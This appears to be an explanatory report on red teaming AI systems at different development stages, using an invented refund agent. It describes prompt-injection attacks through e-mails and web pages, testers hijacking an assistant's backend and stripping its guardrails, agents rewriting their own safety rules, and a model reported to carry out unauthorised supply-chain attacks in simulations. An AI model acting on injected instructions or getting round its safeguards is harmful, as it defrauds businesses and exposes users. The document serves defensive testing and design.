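# When to red team an AI system: prototypes, release candidates and live systems

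## What is tested at each stage of development?

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find out how an AI system can fail or be misused. The testers may work for the developer or an outside organisation, and may use other AI models to generate attacks automatically. Their findings depend a good deal on when they test, because an AI product changes between its first design and the service that customers use.

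*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the Prussian army's tabletop war game of 1812, in which the enemy's pieces were red. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s. Few AI developers knew of the practice when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

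Organisations still define red teaming differently, and the definition determines how early a red team can start. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines it as a check on whether countermeasures hold up against an attacker, which presupposes that countermeasures exist. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term in a similarly narrow sense, to mean stress testing specific safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly, as a search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Majumdar and colleagues go further and want red teams to question a project before anyone has written code. They argue that companies which test only what they have already built miss the original purpose of the exercise. The broad meaning suits a comparison of stages better,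 since the narrow one excludes the earliest stages by definition.

### The model and the finished system

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. A language model, for example, takes in text and produces text. Users interact with the finished system, which combines the model with prompts, tools, filters, monitoring and enforcement. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, and they can be built into the model or added elsewhere in the system. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and can also filter its inputs, watch the logs for abuse or close an abuser's account.

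By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, some of them bare models and some complete applications. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack that succeeds against a bare model may fail against the production system, and that testing only the model will probably miss weaknesses in the databases, filters and other software around the model. The same model also poses far greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

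Even a model's measured ability depends on how the test is set up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off at the highest budget.

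Developers can test both the base model and the product built on it. Microsoft had experts red team the base GPT-4 model before it developed Bing Chat, and had dozens of specialists spend hundreds of hours testing the chat product before release.

### One product in six stages

In an invented example, a retailer wants an AI system to read customers' e-mail, answer it and issue refunds. Such a system is called an agent because it acts through software tools as well as writing text. The retailer further trains an existing language model on the company's past correspondence.

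At first the retailer has only a design document, which lists the tools the agent will have, the data it will read and the largest refund it may issue without a person's approval. The red team looks for weaknesses in this plan. It might ask what the agent will do with an e-mail that contains instructions addressed to it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. Majumdar and colleagues also include in this stage the questions of how users might game the system and whether the planned oversight is practical. A design review can't show how often the model would obey instructions in an e-mail, because there is no running system to observe.

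The next stage is a proof of concept, a minimal build to show that the idea works, usually without safeguards or real users. An engineer connects an off-the-shelf model to a test mailbox and a dummy payment system, so testers can send e-mails and see whether refunds go out. The build has no filters or monitoring, and perhaps no refund limit, and the customers are fictional. A proof of concept is one of the crudest forms of prototype, which is any early working version of a model, safeguard or product that will still change before release.

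Meanwhile the retailer trains its own version of the model and saves copies along the way, known as snapshots or checkpoints. Testers can use a snapshot to examine what the model knows and which requests it refuses, but it may have no mailbox or refund tool attached, and further training will change it. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked for several months on snapshots of GPT-4o at different stages of training and safety work. A retailer that rented a model over the internet would have no snapshots to test. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a company using a commercial model can generally test it only as a black box, without knowledge of its inner workings.

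The release candidate is the version that the retailer will release unless testing reveals a reason not to. It combines the final model with its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), the refund tool and the filters. The retailer runs it in a staging environment, a copy of the live set-up that customers cannot reach. Testers can attack nearly all of the technology, but they cannot yet observe real customers' odd requests or how the fraud department handles live alerts. Some assessors get both an early snapshot and a release candidate of the same model, so they can check directly whether an early finding still holds. OpenAI, for example, stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave third parties early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

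In a limited release, the retailer opens the agent to, say, 2% of its customers, perhaps after letting its own staff use it (internal deployment). Transactions now involve real money, and testers can find out whether anyone notices a suspicious refund. But the first 2% may not resemble the rest, and fraudsters may not yet know the agent exists.

Once the agent is a live service, testers can attack the whole system, including account bans and the people who respond to alarms, but they have less freedom to experiment. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that red teaming a system in operation can slow the service for customers and interfere with its defences. Where that problem is serious, it suggests using a staging or development environment, but cautions that the results may differ from those in operation. Outside testers can also work both before and after release. OpenAI says early access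 to ChatGPT Agent gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a chance to learn the product's architecture. The center red teamed the released system later.

Real projects follow this order only loosely. The retailer's proof of concept may run on a model that its vendor released a year ago, so the model is mature even though the product is at an early stage. A list of the parts that were present therefore describes a test better than the name of the stage does.

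### Four kinds of access

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) classifies tests by such a list. It sorts red teamers' access by the safeguards in place, which it calls mitigations, and presents the scheme as illustrative rather than exhaustive. In the table, "post-training" means the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

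| What testers receive | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model or snapshot before release, no mitigations | Gives a first view of emerging abilities; can guide the earliest post-training | Harder to use and less helpful, so it may not show all the model could do; safety differs from the product's; may need separate technical resources |
| Model before release, partial mitigations | Testers can try refusals and the abilities that post-training adds; can guide the first system-level safeguards and more post-training | Safety still differs from the product's |
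| Model before release, with model-level and system-level mitigations | Testers can try some system-level safeguards as well as post-trained abilities | May not fully match the live product; may lack policy enforcement or detection and response |
| Deployed system, as users meet it | Testers face the complete set of safeguards, including enforcement, and any connected tools within scope | Findings come after users already have access |

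The proof of concept best fits the second row, because the vendor's model has already been trained to refuse some requests but the retailer has not yet built any filters. The retailer's release candidate belongs in the third row, and its limited release and live service belong in the fourth.

Which row is best depends on what the tester wants to learn. A model's refusal of a dangerous request reveals little about whether it could have fulfilled the request, so a tester who wants to measure that ability needs a version without refusals. OpenAI therefore gave versions with and without safety mitigations to organisations that tested cybersecurity and biological risks. By default, it still shares models that it intends to be public or production-ready, and it gives deeper access where an evaluation requires it. Ahmad and colleagues add that later safeguards or better capabilities can make findings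 from an unprotected version obsolete.

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends testing a product repeatedly, with and without its mitigations. Comparing the results helps show how much protection the mitigations provide. The guide also recommends that testers report which access point they used and consider repeating the test on the production version if they tested a different one.

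### Showing that a flaw exists and estimating how often it causes harm

A red team may want to show that a flaw exists or to estimate how often harm will occur. One success is enough to show that a flaw exists. If a single e-mail gets the agent to refund an order that nobody placed, that version of the agent has the flaw, even if a security engineer wrote the e-mail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempts it from most of its criticism of red-team statistics.

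In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) quantifies how strongly a reproduced finding supports the conclusion that a system has a flaw. The finding multiplies the odds of the flaw by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the test procedure reports a harmful output the system cannot produce. If the procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, the finding multiplies the odds by a hundred. This factor does not depend on how typical the testers' behaviour was.

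Estimating how often harm occurs requires much more information. Kaur points out that a harm rate always depends on the test as well as the model, including how the testers provoke the behaviour, how they score it, what kind of attacker they assume and how they draw their sample. Changing any of these test conditions changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that an attempt to trick the refund agent works 1% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues work out what happens if testers make 392 independent attempts and count the whole series as a success when at least one works:

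1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same agent can have an "attack success rate" of 1% or 98%, depending on how many attempts each attacker gets. The lower figure suits a retailer whose attackers each try once, and the higher one suits a retailer facing a patient fraudster with unlimited attempts. Results for Meta's Llama 2 7B model differed in a similar way. Earlier researchers asked it 160 supposedly harmful questions once each and reported that it complied with 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues collected fifty answers to each question, counted a question as a success if any answer complied, and got 83%. They also used a different judge and made the model's answers more random, so the gap is not purely an effect of counting, but it shows how little a percentage conveys on its own.

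Scoring also introduces errors. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each fail on half of the attacks, and an automated judge correctly scores 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Kaur sets three conditions for applying a rate measured in a test to actual use: enough trials to separate a signal from chance, test inputs distributed like those in deployment, and results that hold beyond the particular items in the test. The second condition is the hard one for the retailer. Suppose 20% of the hostile e-mails its engineers write obtain a false refund. If one customer e-mail in 10,000 is hostile and equally skilful, the agent will pay out wrongly on about one e-mail in 50,000. The red team can measure the 20% if it tested the version customers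 will use, but the retailer can learn the one-in-10,000 figure only from its live inbox. Microsoft's planning guide therefore warns readers not to treat individual examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides testing this way in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. In NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming checks whether testers can induce an application to produce forbidden results, and field testing examines the application's effects under regular use. NIST uses the large number of ordinary interactions in field tests to find out whether, how often and for whom an application does harm or good. NIST (2025) reported a pilot that combined all three in one evaluation, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for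 evaluations of this type.

### Systemic flaws, version-specific flaws and the risk profile

Whether an early finding still matters at release depends on its cause. A systemic flaw comes from the design or the training process, so it persists across versions. If the retailer's design lets one model both read strangers' e-mail and approve payments, every later build will have that weakness until someone changes the design. A version-specific flaw belongs to one snapshot, prompt or filter and may disappear at the next change. For example, one snapshot might misread the dates on Dutch invoices and refund orders that are years old, while the next reads them correctly. Version-specific flaws can also appear late. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* notes that changing the system prompt changes how the model responds, even when the underlying model stays the same.

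Testers cannot tell from a single successful attack what kind of flaw they have found. They have to trace the cause, or repeat the attack on a later version and see whether it still works.

Neither sort of finding amounts to a risk profile, which is the set of harms a system can cause, with the likelihood and severity of each in actual use. Red teams often don't assess severity. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises them for ending exercises as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could do anything with it, and for rarely comparing the AI's help with what a motivated person could achieve through an ordinary web search. In the retailer's case, severity depends largely on the refund limit, which is set outside the model. The false-refund flaw is a nuisance if the limit is €20 but could attract organised fraud if it is €5,000. Raising the limit between the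 release candidate and the live service would therefore change the risk profile without any change to the model.

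## What can red teaming a prototype reveal?

Red teaming a prototype is a good way to find systemic flaws. Even a crude build reflects decisions about what the system can read, what it can do and who will use it, and those decisions often last until release. The model's behaviour is less likely to last, because the developer may retrain or replace the model several times before then.

### An e-mail that triggers a refund

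A tester sends the retailer's proof of concept an e-mail that looks like a complaint about a late parcel but contains a hidden instruction to refund an order the sender never placed. The agent calls the refund tool and sends a polite reply.

This happens because a language model receives the retailer's system prompt, the customer's e-mail and the output of any tools as a single sequence, called its context. Database software lets a programmer mark a customer's words as data, which the software will store but never execute. A language model has no such firm boundary between instructions and data. *SPA* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, attributes prompt injection to instructions and data sharing one natural-language channel.

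Safety training gives limited protection against hidden instructions because it teaches models to refuse plainly malicious requests, and a hidden instruction may resemble ordinary office work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned model, if it always tries to be helpful, will act on a helpful-sounding instruction no matter who wrote it. Developers can also train models to give trusted instructions priority. According to a separate paper, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and researchers have tested it mainly on models alone, not on deployed agents.

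An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. *SPA* describes cases in which an agent follows exactly the steps its user intended but uses a value the attacker chose, such as the account number for a bank transfer. The retailer's testers can look for this flaw in the proof of concept by checking which account receives each dummy payment.

### Permissions, records and the power to undo

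A hostile e-mail can cause a false refund only if the agent can issue refunds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes what can reach the agent from what an attacker could access through it. Examining that access reveals excessive permissions. The retailer's agent needs to see only the sender's order to answer a complaint, but if its password opens the whole order database, a single e-mail could expose other customers' addresses. Testers can find most such permissions by listing the agent's tools and passwords and asking what a stranger could do with each.

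In Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us*, testers used only the chat window available to any customer to gain lasting control of a consumer assistant's backend environment at the highest level of access. They removed its guardrails and turned it into a tool for attacking other users of the platform. The testers attributed the ease of the attack to the assistant's configuration, which included instructions to act autonomously and be resourceful. They add that many current products keep their safety rules in a text file that the agent reads and can sometimes rewrite. Their target was a consumer product, but a prototype with the same tools, access and rules would have had the same weakness. The test shows how much damage such a design allows, but not whether the developer later changed it.

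Testers discover missing logs when they try to reconstruct their own attack. Suppose the payment record shows a refund of €400 but nothing links it to the e-mail that caused it. The fraud department could then see the loss but not trace it or find similar cases. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to check during design that the plans include ways to observe and control the system, so that nobody has to add them later.

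Testers can also ask the retailer's staff to stop the agent halfway through a batch of refunds and reverse those already issued. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China, one of whom described a test where the defenders had no way to fix the problem and recover control. His team had broken into the backend of weather-prediction software and paused sensors linked to the AI system.

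A proof of concept often lacks logs and an off switch because nobody has built them yet. Their absence matters if the design prevents adding them later. An engineer can add a log in an afternoon, but if the retailer has chosen a payment service that cannot reverse a transfer, no later version of the agent can undo a false refund.

### Faulty training data and wrong assumptions about users

The retailer plans to train its model on years of correspondence. If its staff used to refund almost anyone who threatened to sue, the model may learn to do the same, and so may every later snapshot. Majumdar and colleagues list other faults to look for in a dataset, including underrepresented groups, old prejudices, and samples planted by an attacker. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that a model may disclose confidential information about individuals, depending on its training data.

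Testing the proof of concept cannot reveal these faults, because its off-the-shelf model was not trained on the letters. The red team can examine the letters before training begins, then test an early snapshot of the model for the behaviors it expects. For example, the team might send the same complaint with and without a legal threat and compare the refunds.

Wrong assumptions about users are harder for engineers to spot on their own. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on an AI system for psychological therapy. Psychologists advised the company during the mock-up and testing phases, and the standard questionnaires were sound in themselves. But when an AI system delivered them, users often felt confused or dissatisfied. Long questionnaires made some users anxious or resistant, so the company shortened them.

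Here the design changed because people did not behave as its makers expected. But the interview does not link the change to a particular build, and the people who exposed the problem were ordinary users who were not trying to attack anything. A red team of only security engineers might have missed the problem. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely drew on research about users and gave vague, inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

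### A test of persistence

Testers can find out whether a false refund comes from a systemic flaw by changing only the model, then only the prompt, then only the data, and checking each time whether the failure persists. The table gives invented results for 50 attempts on each version.

| Version of the proof of concept | False refunds in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original | 31 |
| Another company's model | 12 |
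| New system prompt that warns against instructions in e-mails | 17 |
| New mailbox and order records | 29 |
| Original model and prompt, but the model that reads e-mail cannot call the refund tool | 0 |

The other company's model and the new prompt each reduce false refunds, but neither stops them. Changing the mailbox and records makes no clear difference, since chance could easily explain a gap of two. The failure ends only when the retailer changes the design, which is strong evidence of a systemic flaw. By contrast, the trouble with Dutch invoice dates would end if the testers changed only the snapshot.

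Published research gives reason to expect results like those in the first rows. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) took attacks that had succeeded against one model in a large public competition and tried them on the others. The attacks worked best on the models they were written for, but enough transferred to suggest that the models share underlying vulnerabilities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses another public competition, warns that transfer rates from such competitions may be inflated, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

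The same competition also revealed real differences in how often models failed. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers each, and the number of attackers did not clearly predict a model's failure rate. Changing the model can therefore lower the failure rate considerably without removing the flaw, so testers should record the rate for each version as well as whether any attack succeeded.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that prompt injection is an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, calls prompt-only defences brittle because attackers adapt to them.

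Testers need enough attempts on each version, since a language model may respond differently to the same e-mail on different occasions. If an attack works 20% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A team that tries each version ten times would therefore miss this flaw about once in nine comparisons. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about one in 70,000. Testers should also be free to reword the e-mail for each version, because otherwise they may learn only that one wording has stopped working.

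Once the retailer has trained its own model, the comparison should include the training data. The team might train a second copy on letters corrected to remove the refunds that staff gave to customers who threatened to sue. If the excessive refunds continue with a new prompt and a new base model but stop with the corrected letters, the original letters are the cause. The flaw is still systemic, because every version trained on the original letters would have it. This comparison is expensive, and a company that rents a finished model cannot run it on its supplier's training data.

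A flaw's persistence also doesn't show who can fix it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents probably can't offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on the current class of language models. If that is right, the retailer cannot buy a model that never follows a stray instruction. But the retailer connected the model to a payment system and can change that connection.

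### Redesigning the refund agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. They offer six design patterns that apply this principle to different degrees. In the simplest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In another, one model has tools but never reads the untrusted text, and a separate model without tools handles it.

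The retailer could borrow from both. One model, with no tools, would read each e-mail and return only an order number and a complaint category from a fixed list. Ordinary software would check that the order belongs to the sender, look up the price and refund the card used for the purchase. A hidden instruction could still make the model choose the wrong category, but the attacker would gain little from manipulating the AI, because a dishonest customer could get the same result by claiming that a parcel arrived broken.

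The new design also does less. For example, it cannot help someone who wants store credit for a gift they received, so the retailer's staff would have to handle those requests. The retailer could instead keep the original design and require a person to approve every refund. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and reviewers at a busy shop could easily become overloaded.

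The paper works through ten applications in this way, including an e-mail assistant and a customer-service chatbot. Each case study begins with a naive design that is open to prompt injection, then presents more resistant ones. These are design exercises, so they show that an early finding can lead to a different architecture, but not how often companies make such changes.

Whichever design the retailer chooses, it can keep the hostile e-mail as a regression test, which the team reruns after each change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this for injection cases because filters, prompts and tool descriptions keep changing.

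### Starting before anything exists

Several of these flaws, such as having one model both read strangers' e-mail and approve payments, are visible in a written design before anyone builds a working agent. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin at inception, the first of their seven stages in a system's life. The other six are design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

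At the start of a project, the red team questions the project itself. It might ask the retailer whether a web form could handle most refunds without AI, and which customers would be worse off with an automated service. It also asks managers to state what the system must never do. With a rule such as "never pay anyone except the buyer", later testers know what counts as a failure before they send any e-mails.

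During design, the team examines how the parts of the system will interact and what happens when something unexpected occurs. It then reviews the data, and during development it examines outside software libraries and the AI's connections to the company's existing systems. The last three stages cover live operation and what comes after it. Even a retired refund agent would leave behind customers' letters, and perhaps other software that still depends on it.

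The Japan AI Safety Institute also wants the red team involved from the planning phase, to minimize rework from its later findings. The institute defines red teaming more narrowly, so it calls this early work risk analysis and places the first red-team test later, but still before release. Testers can use a diagram to trace how information enters and leaves the language model and ask whether someone who manipulated its output could attack the whole system. An attacker is unlikely to reach the system's resources through a model that has no access to internal databases or the internet, but may be able to get into a database if other software runs queries that the model writes.

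Both proposals are based on reasoning and on experience from computer security, and neither compares projects that started red teaming early with those that did not. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that lessons from cybersecurity may not apply to AI systems, which behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting.

Companies often start red teaming much later. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, 11 participants described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described red teaming just before public release. Findings that challenged the architecture met resistance because they meant extensive rework and delay. One tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. The sample was small, came from one country and relied partly on participants to recruit others, so the counts are a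 poor guide to the industry. Still, the interviews show that some companies learn about flaws in their architecture only after the software is built, when they are reluctant to change it.

### Forrester's claim and OpenAI's warning

An attack on a proof of concept can show managers flaws in action, whereas a review of a design document can only list possible ones. The research and advisory firm Forrester recommends such attacks partly for this reason. According to its *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, jailbreaking a proof-of-concept agent (getting it to ignore its restrictions) may not provide a full risk profile but "can spotlight systemic flaws and justify deeper investment".

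The article promotes a longer report and a conference talk and gives no cases or figures to support this claim, but the claim fits the refund agent. The hostile e-mail shows how a stranger could get at the retailer's money, and the persistence test shows that the flaw is in the design. Neither test shows how many fraudsters will exploit the flaw or how much they will steal. Not every jailbreak exposes a systemic flaw, either. If testers only get the proof of concept to insult a customer, they have learned how one vendor's model behaves without filters, and the next model may behave differently.

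Ahmad and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that early findings may be "not actionable" because later versions can make them obsolete, but they still consider early access useful for finding unfamiliar risks.

Forrester's advice covers the whole application and is meant for security teams whose companies build generative AI into their own services. Ahmad and colleagues, by contrast, describe a company that trains models, and a model's abilities and refusals change with further training. A finding about refusals may therefore be out of date within weeks, but a finding about how a mailbox connects to a payment system remains valid until someone changes that connection.

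A red teaming finding can be useful even after it becomes obsolete. When red teamers found gaps in the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, the company used their prompts as the starting point for automated tests. It had GPT-4 write many more prompts of the same kind and checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. OpenAI could then run the same tests on later versions of the product.

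### GPT-4o's four phases of testing in 2024

OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-4o produced both lasting and short-lived findings. GPT-4o could listen and reply in speech, which introduced risks that earlier text models did not have. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), external red teamers from 29 countries tested it in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Input and output | Conversations |
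|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early snapshots still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Snapshots with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Snapshots and release candidates with improved safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio, images and text out | Multiple exchanges |
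| 4 | 65 | Final release candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Multiple exchanges in real time |

The testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. In the last phase, they used the iPhone app's voice mode, much as customers would.

During testing, the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with the discovery. The system card does not give the phase of testing, so the case is not evidence that the earliest snapshots were enough to reveal the problem. But testers found it before the voice feature reached the public, and the discovery changed the finished system.

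In response, OpenAI trained the model on examples that used only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and blocks the reply if the voice does not match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 96% of its alarms were correct in English and 95% in other languages, and OpenAI acknowledged that the system might cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

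OpenAI stated that the model still imitated voices unintentionally and that the company relied on the classifier to end the conversation when this happened. Further training did not remove the fault, possibly because the model needed the same ability to speak in the preset voices. This was a systemic flaw by the definition used for the refund agent, and OpenAI contained it with a safeguard outside the model.

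Other early results did not last. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the one it deployed:

| Behaviour tested | Correct in the early version | Correct in the deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Complying with permitted requests to identify a speaker | 70% | 83% |
| Handling questions about a speaker's personal traits | 60% | 84% |

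On questions about personal traits, such as a speaker's intelligence or accent, the error rate fell from 40% in the early version to 16% in the released product. The early figure would therefore have overstated the released product's error rate by a factor of 2.5. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the system card does not link the early version to a particular phase. They still illustrate Ahmad and colleagues' warning, because OpenAI had trained the model to handle these requests between the two versions.

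OpenAI also used the red teamers' recordings, which included many different voices and accents, to help create evaluations of whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

In early testing, some people who tried the model, including red teamers and internal users, spoke as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered such remarks harmless in themselves and added no immediate safeguard, but it called for research into how these effects might develop over longer periods and among more varied users.

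## What can a prototype not show about the finished system?

A prototype test can make the finished system look more or less dangerous than it is. The retailer's proof of concept has no filters, so attackers can fool it more easily than they will fool the live service. But it has only a dummy payment system, so attackers who fool it can't steal anything. Ahmad and colleagues caution that early findings can become obsolete and that red teaming at one point in time may underrate a risk.

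### Later training and new tools

Models usually become more capable between an early snapshot and release, so an early attack may fail only because the model isn't yet good enough to carry it out. Suppose testers send the retailer's first snapshot an e-mail telling it to look up a stranger's order, copy the address and include it in the reply. The snapshot finds the order but fails to follow the remaining instructions and sends an ordinary apology. No safeguard stopped the attack, so the result makes the system look safer than it is. A later version that can follow longer instructions may complete the attack.

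New tools have a similar effect. The retailer might later let the agent track parcels by browsing the web, where it would read pages that strangers can edit. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an attacker could plant malicious code in web pages that an AI system consults, or redirect the system to a fraudulent site. The proof of concept had no browser, so nobody could have tested it for these attacks.

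Tests of a prototype's bad behaviour, by contrast, tend to overstate how often the finished system will misbehave, because developers train models to behave better. For example, GPT-4o's error rate on questions about a speaker's personal traits fell by more than half between the early version and the released one. Testers should therefore say whether they measured what a model can do or what it tends to do. Further training will probably raise a low ability score, and it will often reduce a high rate of misbehaviour, though the reduction is less certain.

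### Missing safeguards

Flaws look worse in a system without safeguards. Anthropic measured how much worse in the system card for its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models. It used about 600 scenarios in which a model operated a computer and encountered hidden text, pop-ups and similar material that were meant to divert it from its user's instructions. The safeguards were training against these attacks and detectors that could halt the model.

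| Model | Attacks that got through, unprotected | Attacks that got through, protected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 29% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 12% |

Testing Opus 4 without its safeguards would have overstated its failure rate by a factor of about 2.6. Testing the models this way would also have changed their ranking, because Sonnet 3.7 did best without safeguards and Opus 4 did best with them, although the gaps are small.

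Ordinary settings can also make a large difference. Anthropic ran a standard set of jailbreaks against Opus 4 without the extra protections it added for release. At least one jailbreak worked on 18% of the requests in the model's normal mode, and on 2% when the model reasoned at length before answering.

Anyone who reports a result from an unprotected version should therefore say which protections were missing and describe the test setting. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach victims through software they rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That finding describes the model's behaviour in the simulations and doesn't establish how the product behaves when customers use it.

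A missing safeguard can also make a result too reassuring, because safeguards are software and have their own bugs. Testers can't discover that a filter stops replies too late if nobody has built the filter yet.

### Safeguards that are too strict

Suppose the retailer's engineers add a filter that blocks every e-mail containing the word "refund". The red team can't get any false refunds, but most customers with a real complaint can't get an answer either. The retailer will have to loosen the filter before release, and the red team's result will not apply to the looser version.

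A prototype has no customers to complain about refusals, so its developers can make it stricter than any product could be. They have a good reason to start strict, since they first want to know whether the defence can work at all. But a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack and still be useless. If testers find no way past a safeguard, that result therefore means little unless they also report how many harmless requests it refused.

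### Different permissions and connections

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can access. The live refund agent might connect to the order database, customers' loyalty points and the warehouse, none of which the proof of concept could access. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that plug-ins (add-ons that extend what a model can do) leave a system highly vulnerable to manipulation if they have excessive privileges. It wants testers to record those privileges.

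Sometimes the prototype has more access than the product. An engineer in a hurry might give it an administrator's password, while the live agent gets an account that can read one order at a time. Testing the prototype would then overstate the product's risk. The retailer can tell whether the early result overstates or understates the risk by comparing the two versions' tools, databases and passwords, without attacking either.

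The finished system also connects to people, such as the fraud department that receives its alerts. A prototype usually has nobody watching it, so testers can carry on long after an attacker on the live system would have lost their account. Even a test of the complete system may leave out some of this protection, because red teaming can set off so many alarms that the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests asking to have some of them temporarily suspended.

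### Missing users

Red teamers have less time than the public and are less varied. Customers will forward long chains of old e-mails, switch languages halfway through a complaint and attach photographs of the wrong parcel, and some of these messages will cause failures that nobody planned for. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends inventing personas based on the expected users to make it easier to imagine different inputs and their effects. This helps, but the personas can't cover kinds of users the team hasn't thought of.

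Users can also change the system. If a model keeps learning from its conversations, an attacker can corrupt it by feeding it bad examples, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out. A prototype that only its developers talk to doesn't face this threat.

Testing a prototype without real users understates the range of possible failures. It also makes failures look more common than they will be in ordinary use, because customers send far fewer hostile messages than testers do.

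### The direction of each error

| Difference from the finished system | Usual error in the early result | Reason | When the opposite can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less training and fewer tools | Too reassuring | The model lacks the skill or the tool to complete an attack | The test measures bad behaviour, which later training may reduce |
| No safeguards | Too alarming | Filters, detectors and account bans would stop some attacks | The safeguards have bugs that nobody can find until they exist |
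| Safeguards too strict for customers | Too reassuring | The developer must loosen them before release | A better design refuses fewer requests and also stops more attacks |
| Different permissions and connections | Too reassuring | A prototype usually has less access, so a hijacked agent can do less | Engineers gave the prototype broader access than the product |
| No real users | Too reassuring about the range of failures | The public will try things that testers did not | The test measures frequency, and testers are far more hostile than customers |

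A prototype may differ from the product in several of these ways at once, and there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to cancel out. Anthropic has published evidence about early and later versions of a filter and a model. The early filter result was too reassuring about the later version, while the early model result was probably too alarming.

### A filter that nobody fully broke

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic designed to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. It used these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

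Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, in which one method makes a guarded model answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Someone without scientific training would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a method that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month trial of the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the model answered. The team estimates that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relied partly on their own accounts of their hours.

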